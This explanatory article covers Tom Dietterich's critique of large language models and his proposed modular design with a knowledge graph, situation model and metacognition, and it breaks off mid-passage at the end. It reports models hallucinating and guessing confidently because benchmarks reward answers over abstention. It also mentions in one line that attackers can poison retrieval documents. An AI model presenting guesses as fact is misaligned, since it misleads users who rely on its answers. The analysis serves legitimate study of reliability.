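# Tom Dietterich's critique of large language models and the modular systems he proposes instead

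## Dietterich, his talks and the ideas they assume

Tom Dietterich is an American computer scientist, a professor emeritus at Oregon State University and a pioneer of machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from data instead of following programmers' rules. In July 2023 he began giving a talk about large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An LLM learns to predict the next piece of a text, and its developers then usually train it further to answer questions and act as users want. Dietterich argues that such a network is the wrong place to keep facts. He proposes a modular system instead, with different functions in separate parts that engineers can each inspect, test and replace.

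Dietterich took his doctorate at Stanford in 1984 and spent his academic career at Oregon State. He has more than 200 refereed publications and in 2024 won the research excellence award of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, according to the committee biographies in the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), which he helped write. He edited the journal *Machine Learning* from 1992 to 1998 and co-founded a free rival, the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, in 2000. He is a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scholarly society in the field.

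Dietterich now chairs the computer science section of arXiv, the site where researchers post papers before peer review. In May 2026 he announced the site's policy on careless use of AI, which 404 Media summarized as a one-year ban for authors who submit obviously AI-generated work. The evidence that can lead to a suspension includes references to papers that do not exist, one of the faults he lectures about (CERN Courier, 2026).

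Dietterich was speaking about reliability well before he turned to chatbots. His own list, *Talks by Thomas G. Dietterich*, includes a 2016 presidential address to AAAI on robust AI, a 2019 lecture on what AI researchers can learn from high-reliability human organizations, and many lectures on anomaly detection, the problem of spotting inputs unlike those a system has received before.

### The talk

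Dietterich first gave "What's Wrong with Large Language Models and What We Should Be Building Instead" on 4 July 2023 in Valencia, at ValgrAI, a Spanish graduate school and research network for AI. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, was four months old. In 2024 he gave the talk in India, at a data science conference in Bangalore on 5 January, at IIT Madras later that month and at IIT Bombay in March. He gave it at the Johns Hopkins Institute for Assured Autonomy on 19 April, and in his list of talks he wrote beside that one, "I think this is the best version of this talk." The last date he lists for it is 6 June 2024, at Data Science Africa in Nyeri, Kenya. So the failures he shows come from GPT-4 and older models, several generations behind those of late 2026.

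Dietterich opens the Kenya slides, *What's Wrong with Large Language Models and What We Should be Building Instead* (2024), with four take-home messages. He says that LLMs have many flaws, that companies are spending heavily to work around them, that researchers should build a new kind of large model without these flaws, and that AI is far from solved. The third message is a call for another large model, not a return to hand-written rules, and his design still uses an LLM to handle language.

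Dietterich readily acknowledges what existing models can do. They converse and answer questions across a wide range of human knowledge, summarize and revise documents, and write code in Python, SQL or Excel from a description in English. They also learn new tasks from a few examples in the prompt, without retraining, which is called in-context learning. Dietterich describes LLMs as "our first case of creating a broadly-knowledgeable AI system". He appears to have made this point from the start. *What's Wrong with LLMs (Large Language Models) and What We Should be Building Instead* (atakancetinsoy, 2023), an account of the Valencia talk on the blog of BigML, where he is chief scientist, includes it. His own proposal therefore has to match the breadth of knowledge of LLMs, since most users would not find it worthwhile to switch to a system that knew less.

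In the abstract in Oregon State University's notice for the same talk, *What's wrong with LLMs and what we should be building instead*, Dietterich writes that the modular alternative "can address all of the shortcomings of LLMs". By the time he spoke in Kenya, however, his slides marked one shortcoming, poor non-linguistic knowledge (of spatial layout, for instance), as unaddressed, and his summary ended with "There are many, many details to be worked out!!"

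### Predicting the next word

Dietterich's critique starts from how an LLM produces text, which he explained in a talk to a general audience in Chicago in September 2025. In his slides, *The Many Flavors of Artificial Intelligence & Understanding Large Language Models*, he defines a language model as a representation of the sequences of words that appear in a language. To illustrate this, he counted words in two Sherlock Holmes collections, *The Adventures* and *The Casebook*.

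The simplest model, a unigram model, stores only the frequency of each word. If a word *w* appears *c(w)* times in a text of *N* words, the model gives it the probability *c(w)/N*. A program generates text by drawing words at random with these probabilities, which produces incoherent text such as "Pipe-rack that. Of the to and can it in he wings".

A bigram model counts pairs. The probability of *w* now depends on the word *v* just before it:

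$$P(w \mid v) = \frac{c(v\,w)}{c(v)}$$

Every pair of neighbouring words in the output therefore occurs somewhere in the stories. Short stretches make sense ("Said Miss Violet de Merville coldly"), but longer ones don't, because the program chooses each word using only the one before it.

A trigram model, which chooses each word based on the previous two, produces whole clauses that hold together. In one of Dietterich's samples, a speaker remarks that "her dowry will run to considerably over the telephone directory". In the original story, the dowry runs to considerably over the six figures. But after writing "over the", the program uses only those two words to choose the next one. Elsewhere in the stories "over the" is followed by "telephone", so the sentence switches from one story to another.

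Looking back further would help, but counting soon gives out. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion different triples, and almost no passage of a hundred words ever occurs twice, so there is nothing to count. An LLM replaces the table of counts with a neural network that estimates the probability of the next word from several thousand preceding ones. The network learns how much weight to give each earlier word when it predicts the next, a mechanism that researchers call attention. (Real systems work with pieces of words, called tokens, but the principle is the same.)

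Dietterich gave the opening of the dowry sentence to Microsoft Copilot, an LLM-based assistant. It continued "more than her father lets on" and then, citing rumour, put the sum at about five thousand pounds. The grammar and period style are right, and the sentence stays on its subject, but the sum in Conan Doyle's text has six figures. This hardly counts as an error, since nobody had asked Copilot to recall the story. It does illustrate Dietterich's worry that a continuation can be entirely plausible and have no connection to the facts. He calls what LLMs do mimicry of human language, and warns that their plausible answers "aren't necessarily correct".

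The example explains the goal of training but not what a network must work out internally to reach it. Following a proof, for instance, may help a network predict the next line well. The Holmes word counts cannot show how far LLMs follow proofs in this way.

### Databases, knowledge bases and knowledge graphs

Dietterich measures LLMs against an older kind of system that stores information as separate records. The simplest example is a database, a collection of data organized, usually in tables, so that a program can query it. His slides show one with four rows, each giving a business executive's ID number, name and state. A query for Sundar Pichai's state returns California. A query for Karen Lynch, who has no row, returns "unknown", so the user can see when the database has no record of someone.

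A knowledge base is a store of explicit statements about the world that people or programs can look up, correct and trace to a source. It can take many forms, and Dietterich favours the knowledge graph, which consists of things and the named relations between them. A single statement in it is a triple: a thing, a relation, and another thing or value. His example in Kenya starts from a Wikipedia sentence about a Las Vegas television station, from which one can read off triples such as these:

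- (KTNV-TV, instance of, television station)
- (KTNV-TV, owner, E. W. Scripps Company)
- (KTNV-TV, affiliated with, ABC)

If Scripps sells the station, an editor changes only the second triple. A program can also chain triples. To find the other stations that KTNV-TV's owner holds, it follows the "owner" link to Scripps and then follows Scripps's ownership links to its other stations. This works only if everyone who adds to the graph uses the same names for the same relations. The agreed list of kinds of things and relations is the graph's ontology.

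This is familiar technology. In Chicago, Dietterich pointed to Google's Knowledge Graph, which is related to the information boxes beside search results, and drew a small graph linking Albert Einstein to special relativity and the photoelectric effect as notable works. Older knowledge bases could not handle language as easily as LLMs do.

### The standard from safety engineering

In 2025 Dietterich lectured on how to use machine learning in machines that can kill people. These talks mostly concern vehicles and aircraft rather than chatbots, but they show what he expects of a trustworthy system.

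In *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, a talk at Arizona State University in April, Dietterich (2025) explained the traditional safety procedure using the example of a truck on a freeway. Engineers first define the conditions in which the truck may operate, called its operational design domain. They then work through scenarios. If a car cuts in from the left, for example, the truck might hit it or swerve off the road. They estimate the probability and severity of each harm and settle on a risk that society will accept. Dietterich's figure is one death in 10⁸ hours of driving, or about 11,400 years of continuous driving. Next they divide the design and its requirements into subsystems and components, so that each part has its own target and a test to show that it meets it. They add safeguards such as redundant subsystems, then verify that the whole system meets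 its requirements and keep monitoring it after deployment.

Machine learning developers instead gather as much data as they can, often data collected for another purpose, and train on all of it. Learning theory offers guarantees only for inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training data. Dietterich notes that the error can be arbitrarily large if the truck operates mostly in conditions that the data barely covers.

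A learned component also comes without a specification to test it against, beyond its training examples. Dietterich suggests a partial substitute. Take two neighbouring training examples, *x₁* and *x₂*, and ask how far the learned function *f* strays from a straight line between them:

$$\max_{\alpha \in [0,1]} \left| f(\alpha x_1 + (1-\alpha)x_2) - \left[\alpha f(x_1) + (1-\alpha) f(x_2)\right] \right|$$

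A small value means the function behaves well between the two points. A large one shows where to collect another example and retrain. He offered this as a thesis proposal and warned that existing methods for computing the bound may not scale.

A simulation of normal driving would almost never produce a rare harm, so engineers estimate the risk by simulating from a distribution *Q* that makes harmful situations common. They then weight each harmful situation *s* by *P(s)/Q(s)*, where *P(s)* is its probability in normal operation. Dietterich cites a study of a runway-detection system in which 57.2% of the samples chosen this way fell in failure regions, compared with 0.6% under plain random sampling. The estimated failure probability was 5.8 in a thousand.

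All of this deals with hazards that somebody anticipated. For the rest, designers need monitors that detect when the world no longer resembles the training data, and the evidence suggests this is difficult. In an experiment by Dietterich and his colleague Guyer, a network trained to recognize six classes of image was shown images from four classes it had never seen. It placed many of them inside the clusters it had formed for the familiar classes, where nothing distinguished them as new. Larger vision models have since brought major improvements, but Dietterich holds that no method can guarantee to detect all novelty.

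The National Academies report makes the same case. Dietterich served on the committee that wrote it, which George Pappas of the University of Pennsylvania chaired, so the report represents a consensus rather than his views alone. It compares the accuracy of a leading image classifier on a standard benchmark, 97.0%, with the error rate of 10⁻⁹ that safety-critical systems commonly demand. The comparison is loose, since safety standards usually count failures per hour and the benchmark counts mistakes per image, but the gap is too large for any change of units to close. The committee concluded that existing machine-learning methods cannot close it alone, and that the system around the component has to supply the missing reliability. For example, if six detectors each missed 3% of obstacles and their misses were independent, fewer than one obstacle in a billion would get past all six. But six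 copies of one camera system would tend to fail together in the same fog, which is a reason to add radar and lidar, sensors that can work when cameras fail.

The report recommends an "outer loop" for handling novelty. Dietterich described it at a webinar on the report, as Frueh recounts in *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). Automated checks detect and characterize the unfamiliar case, and people and software then collect new data, retrain the system and validate it again. Dietterich also said at the webinar that machine-learning researchers have generally cared about average-case accuracy, whereas safety engineers worry about the worst case.

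Dietterich's proposal for LLMs clearly resembles this approach, with separate parts, a test for each, and something that monitors the whole. In the Kenya slides, however, he bases his argument for the modules on neuroscience instead, citing evidence that separate brain regions handle language, planning and the other functions. The committee did not focus on "purely cyber systems (e.g., chatbots)", but it judged that LLMs do not currently meet safety standards, partly because they hallucinate, or present false statements as fact.

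Dietterich addressed general-purpose AI directly on one slide of *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*, a talk he gave in Paris in February 2025. He observed that such systems have no defined operational design domain outside narrow applications, and that the companies and regulators responsible for keeping them safe are poorly prepared for the job. Splitting a chatbot into modules would not fix either problem. An engineer could test the factual store against its sources, but would still have no list of the situations in which people will use the whole system.

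## Why Dietterich says a language model is not a knowledge base

In the slides for his 2024 talk in Kenya, Dietterich lists eight shortcomings of LLMs:

- They produce incorrect and self-contradictory answers.
- They produce dangerous and socially unacceptable ones, such as instructions for committing crimes.
- They are extremely expensive to train, retrain and run.
- Their knowledge is hard to update, because the facts sit in the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.
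- There is no easy way to tell which source documents are responsible for an answer.
- Their non-linguistic knowledge is poor.
- Dialogues with them can go "off the rails".
- They are poor at planning and reasoning.

The examples beside these items mostly date from 2022 and 2023, and Dietterich notes that the fault in one, a screenshot from December 2022, "appears to have been fixed subsequently". For factual error, he gives GPT-4 a hallucination rate of 40% on adversarial questions, citing OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The report's text doesn't give this rate. Dietterich presumably read it off a chart of accuracy on nine internal sets of questions meant to trip the model up, on which GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points above GPT-3.5. He showed the figure again in Chicago in September 2025, two and a half years after GPT-4 came out. It is now out of date, and it never measured how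 often the model erred on ordinary questions.

In the Chicago talk, Dietterich shortened his main list of problems to hallucination, attribution and what he calls popularity bias. He granted that Microsoft and Google could now sometimes link an answer to supporting documents. He also warned that LLMs often write buggy or insecure code because they learned from such code, and that students and programmers who rely on them do not learn to do the work well. He advised people never to trust an LLM's output and to check the linked pages when the answer matters.

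### The database analogy

Dietterich traces the problems with LLMs to one cause, which is that they are not knowledge bases but "probabilistic models of knowledge bases". Engineers build statistical models of ordinary databases too, but they use them for jobs where an approximate answer will do, not to look up records. Such a model can flag an age of "2023" as a probable error, or estimate how big an intermediate table will get while a query runs.

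Of the four executives in Dietterich's toy table, three work in California and one in Oregon. Karen Lynch is not in the table, so the database returns "unknown" when asked for her state. A model that has kept only the proportions answers California with 75% probability and Oregon with 25%, leaving none for the correct answer, Rhode Island.

This toy model is far cruder than an LLM because it discards the names, so it would give the same answer about Sundar Pichai, who does have a row. An LLM uses the name in the question to predict the next words, and if the training text repeats a fact often enough, the prediction amounts to a stored record. The analogy should therefore hold for obscure people but not for famous ones.

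McCoy, Yao and colleagues showed this in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) by asking GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for the birthdays of public figures, sorted by how often their names occur in a large sample of web text. GPT-4 was right 99% of the time about the most-mentioned people and 23% of the time about the least-mentioned. GPT-3.5 fell from 99% to 9%. Every one of these birthdays is on Wikipedia, so a simple lookup would have scored 100%. GPT-4's wrong answers can look the same as correct ones. For example, it gave 16 November 1960 as the birthday of Jacques Hanegraaf, who was born on 14 December 1960.

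Still, even 23% is far better than chance, since a model that had learned only how common each date is would get almost none right. An LLM evidently holds many individual facts, including some rare ones. But unlike a database, it has no reliable way to distinguish a stored fact from a likely guess.

### "Auto-correcting the world"

Dietterich takes a second point from McCoy and colleagues, that LLMs do worse when the right answer is an unusual one. Their reasoning starts from Bayes' rule. To find the best output for a given input, a system must in effect maximize

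$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{output}) \cdot P(\text{output})$$

If the task has only one correct answer, the first factor should be enough to determine it. But a network estimates that factor imperfectly, and where the estimate is uncertain, the second factor, how common the output is in general, biases the answer towards familiar text.

The researchers tested this with rot-13, a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places in the alphabet. Decoding is mechanical, so it should be equally easy for any message. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was an ordinary sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words. When the researchers put one unlikely word in an otherwise ordinary sentence, GPT-4 tended to replace it, which Dietterich calls "auto-correcting the world". For example, it decoded "collaborate with otters" as "collaborate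 with others".

Accuracy was also lower on rare tasks. GPT-4 correctly sorted 80% of word lists into alphabetical order but only 32% into reverse alphabetical order, which is mentioned about 150 times less often in web text. Ascending and descending order are about equally common for numbers, and GPT-4 scored 82% on ascending and 80% on descending.

McCoy and colleagues claim that some cases are harder for LLMs than others, not that LLMs can't do them, and they mostly used plain prompts without step-by-step reasoning. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), they tested o1, OpenAI's first model trained specifically to reason, and reported large improvements but the same pattern of sensitivity to probability. That model is now two years old. A knowledge graph would not decode a cipher, so these results support Dietterich's view of LLMs as statistical systems more than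 they support his remedy. The birthdays are better evidence for an external store of facts.

Dietterich's own examples of popularity bias are anecdotes. In 2024 he asked ChatGPT how many grazing animals lived in South America before Columbus, and it gave the estimated human population instead. He suspects this happened because people ask about the human population far more often. He also thinks GPT-4 and its predecessor called 9.11 larger than 9.5 because they confused 9.11 with the date of the September 11 attacks.

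### Retrieval and citations

Among the repairs Dietterich judges inadequate, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the closest to his own design. Before the model answers, a program uses the question to search a collection of documents or a knowledge graph, then gives the model what it finds. He says that with RAG, people can update the documents without retraining the network, answers can cite their sources, the model hallucinates less, and the network can be a tenth of the size. But he objects that facts in the network's weights can interfere with the retrieved ones, that an attacker can poison the documents, and that the citations are often bad.

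Dietterich bases his last objection on *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023). Liu and colleagues put 1,450 queries to Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat in early 2023 and had people check the responses sentence by sentence. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they accompanied. Dietterich gives the inverse figures, saying that 48.5% of sentences lacked full support and 25.5% of cited documents were "irrelevant". "Irrelevant" is too strong, because a page that supported only part of a sentence could also fail the test. An unsupported sentence may also be true. Still, the results were poor for anyone following his advice to check the links, and Liu and colleagues found that the responses people rated as more useful tended to have less accurate citations.

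Those numbers describe products from early 2023 and should not be applied to the search assistants of late 2026. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) offers newer evidence on the interference problem. It describes models whose pretraining suppresses the recall of facts, so that they depend on the evidence they are given. When all the models could decline to answer, the answers these models gave were correct more often than those of ordinary models, by 17.4 percentage points on average, and the share of all the facts they recovered was 3.1 points higher. The gains in calibration were largest where the evidence was incomplete or misleading. This supports Dietterich's suspicion that facts stored in a model's weights interfere with its use of the evidence it is given. However, the improved systems are still LLMs, so a change in training can achieve some of the separation he wants.

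### Consistency checks

An LLM can contradict itself from one question to the next. One repair is to ask it several logically related questions, weight each answer by the model's confidence, and use a program called a MaxSAT solver to make the answers consistent by reversing those with the least total weight. Suppose a model answers yes to "Is an ostrich a bird?" with weight 0.9, yes to "Can all birds fly?" with weight 0.6, and no to "Can an ostrich fly?" with weight 0.8. These answers cannot all be true. The second has the lowest weight, so the solver changes it to no. In another repair, self-refinement, the model criticizes its own draft and rewrites it.

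Dietterich objects that neither method addresses the underlying cause of the inconsistency. A solver also cannot correct a model's wrong answers when they are consistent with each other.

A simpler check nevertheless works quite well on recent models. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, which *Nature* published in 2026, Adam Kalai of OpenAI and his colleagues had each of four models answer 4,326 short factual questions twice. The same model then judged whether its two answers agreed, and the system declined to answer if they did not. The article gives the share of right answers and a score of right minus wrong, from which the share of wrong answers follows:

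| Model | Right, no check | Wrong, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers for three of the models and a third for Claude Opus 4.5, which was already declining many questions. It also removed some of every model's right answers. Dietterich is correct that the check does not fix the cause of the wrong answers. But such a check can only work if a model's guesses vary more than the answers it knows, so its outputs must contain information about what it does not know.

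### Human ratings and calibration

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is mainly used to reduce dangerous and offensive answers. People rate an LLM's outputs, and developers train a second network to predict the ratings. The developers then adjust the LLM so that its outputs get high predicted ratings, while changing its probabilities as little as possible. Dietterich objects that this reduces toxic output without eliminating it, and that the resulting definition of "inappropriate" reflects human biases in a form nobody can inspect. He adds that RLHF "seriously damages output calibration".

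A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. OpenAI measured GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice exam questions, using the probability the model gave to each option as its confidence. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, confidence generally matched accuracy before the later stages of training, which included RLHF, but calibration was significantly worse afterwards. But the report also credits RLHF with large gains on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model can distinguish facts from appealing falsehoods.

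A likely reason is that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) explains, so they may score a plausible invention higher than an admission of ignorance.

The damage is at least partly reversible. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) reports that when researchers asked GPT-4 for its confidence, the figures it stated were substantially better calibrated than its internal probabilities. In *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025), GPT-4o reported total certainty on 22.7% of one set of exam questions, and its smaller version did so on 45.7%. After a statistical correction that maps raw confidence to observed accuracy, GPT-4o's confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of no more than 4.8 percentage points on any benchmark. Retraining can also help. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026),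 a small Qwen model regained good calibration through further training on examples of correct answers, after its developers' reinforcement learning had made it less well calibrated.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that the usual training still degrades calibration because developers generally don't measure it. It cites a finding that models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user. Dietterich's complaint therefore still applies, but it concerns how companies train LLMs and is not in itself a reason to move facts out of the network.

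### The rival explanation: tests that reward guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) offer the main alternative to Dietterich's diagnosis. They agree that the first stage of training produces falsehoods, but argue that these survive the later stages because of how the field grades models.

Their account of the first stage is mathematical. Suppose the training text contains no errors at all. Any language model can double as a classifier of statements, if one counts a statement as valid when the model gives it a probability above some threshold. Let *err* be the share of the model's output that is false, and *err*ᵢᵢᵥ the classifier's error rate on an even mixture of true statements and random false ones. Then

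$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

where $|\mathcal{V}|$ and $|\mathcal{E}|$ are the numbers of valid and false plausible statements, and *δ* is a measure of miscalibration that the first stage of training keeps small. For birthdays the middle term is small too, since each person has 364 wrong dates. So a model that cannot tell true statements from false ones will also generate false ones.

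A model can know a birthday only if it has seen it in training, because birthdays, unlike spelling, follow no pattern that a network can learn. Kalai and colleagues use Alan Turing's estimator, which takes the share of items that appear exactly once in a sample as an estimate of how much remains unseen. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a model should be expected to hallucinate on at least 20% of them after the first stage of training. This result does not depend on next-word prediction or on any particular kind of network.

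Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that tests discourage it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for admitting ignorance. On those benchmarks, if an answer has a 60% chance of being correct, giving it earns 0.6 points on average, while abstaining earns none. Guessing raises the expected score even when the chance of being correct is only 1%.

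Penalties change the sum. If a right answer earns 1 point and an error costs 3, a guess made with confidence *p* scores on average

$$p - 3(1-p) = 4p - 3$$

If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 and abstaining scores 0, a model that guesses at 60% confidence has an expected score of −0.6. Guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining only when confidence is above 75%. More generally, a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) makes *t* the break-even confidence, so a threshold of 90% requires a penalty of 9. Kalai and colleagues propose that mainstream benchmarks adopt such penalties and state them in each question.

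Accuracy scores can mislead. In the *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues compare two small OpenAI models on the same factual questions. The older o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy, but it answers almost every question and gets more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often declines to answer.

Their test of the four larger models is less encouraging. The models abstained more as the penalty stated in the question rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four still scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering. Telling a model the penalty for an error is not enough. The experiment also did not train any model under the new grading, so it does not show how much hallucination such training would remove.

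This only partly refutes the claim that the architecture is at fault. The inequality is close to a precise version of Dietterich's database analogy, since it shows how a model fitted to text will produce plausible falsehoods about facts that the text barely covers. The disagreement is over whether hallucinations can then be avoided. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, argues that they can, because models can abstain when uncertain. Yet the system that Kalai and colleagues offer as proof supports Dietterich's case, because it consists of a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" to everything else.

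The *Nature* article also notes that invented references have been a prominent kind of hallucination, even though most publications are mentioned several times in the training text and the argument about one-off facts would therefore predict few errors. Kalai and colleagues concede that the network may be a poor way to represent such facts, and suggest that it is less reliable than a database of titles. Search doesn't remove the incentive problem, because ordinary grading still rewards a guess whenever the search fails.

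Dietterich's explanation of where the errors start is therefore well supported. He goes further when he suggests that developers must replace the LLM as the store of facts to eliminate those errors. That does not follow, because an LLM might learn to decline to answer. Even with better grading, though, its knowledge would still be hard to update and its answers hard to trace.

### Whether models know which facts they know

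An LLM can decline to answer at the right moments only if something in it distinguishes knowledge from guesswork. Dietterich was aware of research on this. The notes for his January 2024 podcast interview, TWIML AI's *AI Trends 2024* (2024), list several papers, including *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), which presents a tool for measuring how reliable LLMs seem to people, cites that paper as evidence that larger models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions and can evaluate their own answers.

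Acting on that knowledge is harder. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a benchmark of difficult factual questions that models must answer without search, with a penalty for wrong answers. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model does not answer correctly. In May 2026 the blog Live in the Future listed rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7, and put the accuracy of all three at about 57%. On those figures, out of 100 questions GPT-5.5 would answer 57 correctly and about 37 wrongly, and decline 6. Claude Opus 4.7 would answer about 15 wrongly and decline 28. Models with similar knowledge can evidently differ a great deal in how often they guess instead of declining, which fits the view that training and incentives matter. But even Claude Opus 4.7, which had the lowest rate of the three, gave a wrong answer to over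 a third of the questions it did not get right.

These rates are not comparable with Dietterich's 40%, because the questions are different and his figure counts errors among all questions, not just the ones the model failed.

*KGHaluBench* (2026), which builds its questions from a knowledge graph, shows the same contrast between two small open models. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each described 38.8% of the things in the test correctly, but Llama hallucinated on 30% and Gemma on 58.7%, because Llama declined far more often. However, GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half the questions, which *KGHaluBench* treats as a serious limit on their usefulness. It recommends that a model also refer the user to a reliable source when it declines.

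## The modular system he proposes

Dietterich proposes a system that gives separate modules the jobs an LLM does in one network, and adds several functions he thinks LLMs lack. In his abstract for Oregon State University's notice, he suggests building it with a mix of machine learning and ordinary engineering, and he calls this part of the talk speculation. The diagram in his Kenya slides has eight parts. The table lists them with the flaws they are meant to fix, and some of the pairings are inferred from what each part does.

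| Part | Job | Flaw it should cure |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Understand and produce text | High cost, if the network can be smaller |
| Common sense | Hold everyday knowledge that people rarely state | No particular flaw named |
| Factual knowledge | Hold facts as explicit statements | Hallucination, inconsistency, outdated facts, missing sources |
| Episodic memory | Record particular events and retrieve them later | Dialogues that go off the rails |
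| Situation model | Track what a conversation is about, including each party's goals, plans and beliefs | Dialogues that go off the rails |
| Planning | Work out a sequence of actions | Poor planning |
| Formal reasoning | Draw logical and mathematical conclusions | Poor reasoning |
| Metacognition | Monitor the system's output and coordinate the other parts | Dangerous and unacceptable answers |

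Dietterich's talk contains no design for a planner. One slide lists "planning failures" right after non-linguistic knowledge, which it marks as unaddressed. He could mean that planning failures are also unaddressed, or that the planning component should fix them. The closest he comes to a design is a fix he reports for existing models, in which a program called VAL checks GPT-4's plans and sends back the errors it finds. He says this brought a big improvement on 50 planning problems that GPT-4 had previously failed.

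He gives far more detail about the factual store and the situation model.

### Changing one fact

The Wikipedia passage about KTNV-TV, the Las Vegas station, yields more than the three triples given earlier. It also mentions a sister station, KMCC, so one can add:

- (KTNV-TV, located in, Las Vegas)
- (KMCC, instance of, television station)
- (KMCC, owner, E. W. Scripps Company)
- (KMCC, operator, Ion Television)

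Suppose Scripps sells KTNV-TV, but not KMCC, to a company called Newco. After an editor changes the owner in that one triple, every later query gets the new answer, including indirect ones such as "Who owns the ABC station in Las Vegas?" Dietterich's graph labels ownership in both directions, so the software must also remove KTNV-TV from the list of things Scripps owns, which it can do automatically.

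An LLM has no such record to edit. Its developers can train it further on reports of the sale, but it has already learned from every older page that names Scripps. They can also try to find and alter the weights that encode the fact. *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024) explains that this is difficult because an edit should change some related facts and leave many others alone. Here, the LLM should stop listing KTNV-TV among Scripps's stations but keep listing KMCC.

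Someone still has to notice the sale and confirm it. If the editor overwrites the old triple, the graph no longer records who owned the station before, so a serious knowledge base would also need dates.

### Learning to query and update the graph

Dietterich doesn't want people to write all these triples by hand. In his training scheme, a language network reads text and produces more text, as an LLM does, but it also sends queries and updates to a knowledge graph and receives answers. It should write a new triple when it reads that Newco has bought KTNV-TV, and look that triple up when someone asks who owns the station. The system can also extend the ontology by adding a new kind of relation when the existing ones don't fit.

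He calls this end-to-end training because it uses errors in the final text to adjust the whole process, including the choice of queries. This goes further than RAG, which TWIML AI's notes on his 2024 interview describe as "a sort of memory module for LLMs". RAG usually adds documents to a network that has already learned many facts, whereas Dietterich wants the network to learn language without learning those facts.

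Training the updates looks like the hardest part. An error from a bad query shows up at once in the next sentence, but a bad update may do no harm until another text involves that fact, perhaps millions of sentences later. The slides don't explain how the training would trace the error back to the update.

### The dialogue loop

For conversation, Dietterich adds a situation model. It records the system's goals and its plan for the conversation, along with the user's goals and as much of the user's plan as the system has worked out. It also records what each side believes and has asserted, and how the conversation so far serves the two plans. On each turn, an encoder takes the conversation and the existing situation model and updates the model to reflect what the user has just said. A decoder then uses the updated model to extend the system's plan, retrieve relevant knowledge from the graph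 and produce the reply.

Suppose a user writes, "I want to complain about a programme on KTNV. Who owns it?" The encoder records the goal of complaining. The decoder plans to name the owner and then help with the complaint, retrieves the ownership triple and answers "Scripps". If the user replies, "Isn't it ABC?", the encoder records a belief that conflicts with the knowledge graph. The decoder can then retrieve the "affiliated with" triple and explain that ABC supplies programmes to the station but doesn't own it. The complaint is still recorded as the user's goal, so the system can return to it.

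Dietterich proposes training the loop end to end to predict the next phrase. Ordinary dialogues can then serve as training data, but they rarely state the speakers' goals and beliefs, so a network could learn to predict phrases well while filling the situation model with codes that no engineer can read. To keep the situation model inspectable, developers would probably need labelled examples or some other constraint on its contents.

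### The argument from the brain

Dietterich bases his neuroscientific case for separate parts on the 2023 version of the paper by Mahowald and colleagues. They distinguish formal linguistic competence, which is knowledge of the rules and patterns of a language, from functional competence, which is the ability to use language in the world. Functional competence draws on reasoning, knowledge of the world, and the ability to track situations and understand other people.

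Their evidence comes from brain scans and patients. A network of areas, usually in the left hemisphere, responds when people read, hear or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, follow computer code or reason about what someone else is thinking. Some people with global aphasia, who have lost nearly all language, can still play chess and solve arithmetic problems. Conversely, people with semantic dementia can still speak but lose knowledge such as the usual colour of a pumpkin, even when tested with pictures. Some evidence also supports a separate situation model, since the brain's language areas don't seem to track structure beyond the clause, while another network tracks stories whether or not they are told in words.

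This evidence supports some of Dietterich's divisions better than others. Mahowald and colleagues treat factual and common-sense knowledge together, whereas Dietterich makes them separate components. The four capacities they review do not include episodic memory or metacognition. They also accept that a system without modules could in principle behave the same way, and that modules might emerge during training without anyone designing them.

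Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) looked for such emergent modules in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* They studied five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Five of their tasks tested formal competence, such as choosing "are" after "The keys on the cabinet", and five tested functional competence, such as naming the capital of France. For each task they searched for a circuit, a small set of connections that preserves at least 85% of the model's performance when the rest of the network carries signals from a misleading input.

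They first measured how many connections two circuits *C₁* and *C₂* share:

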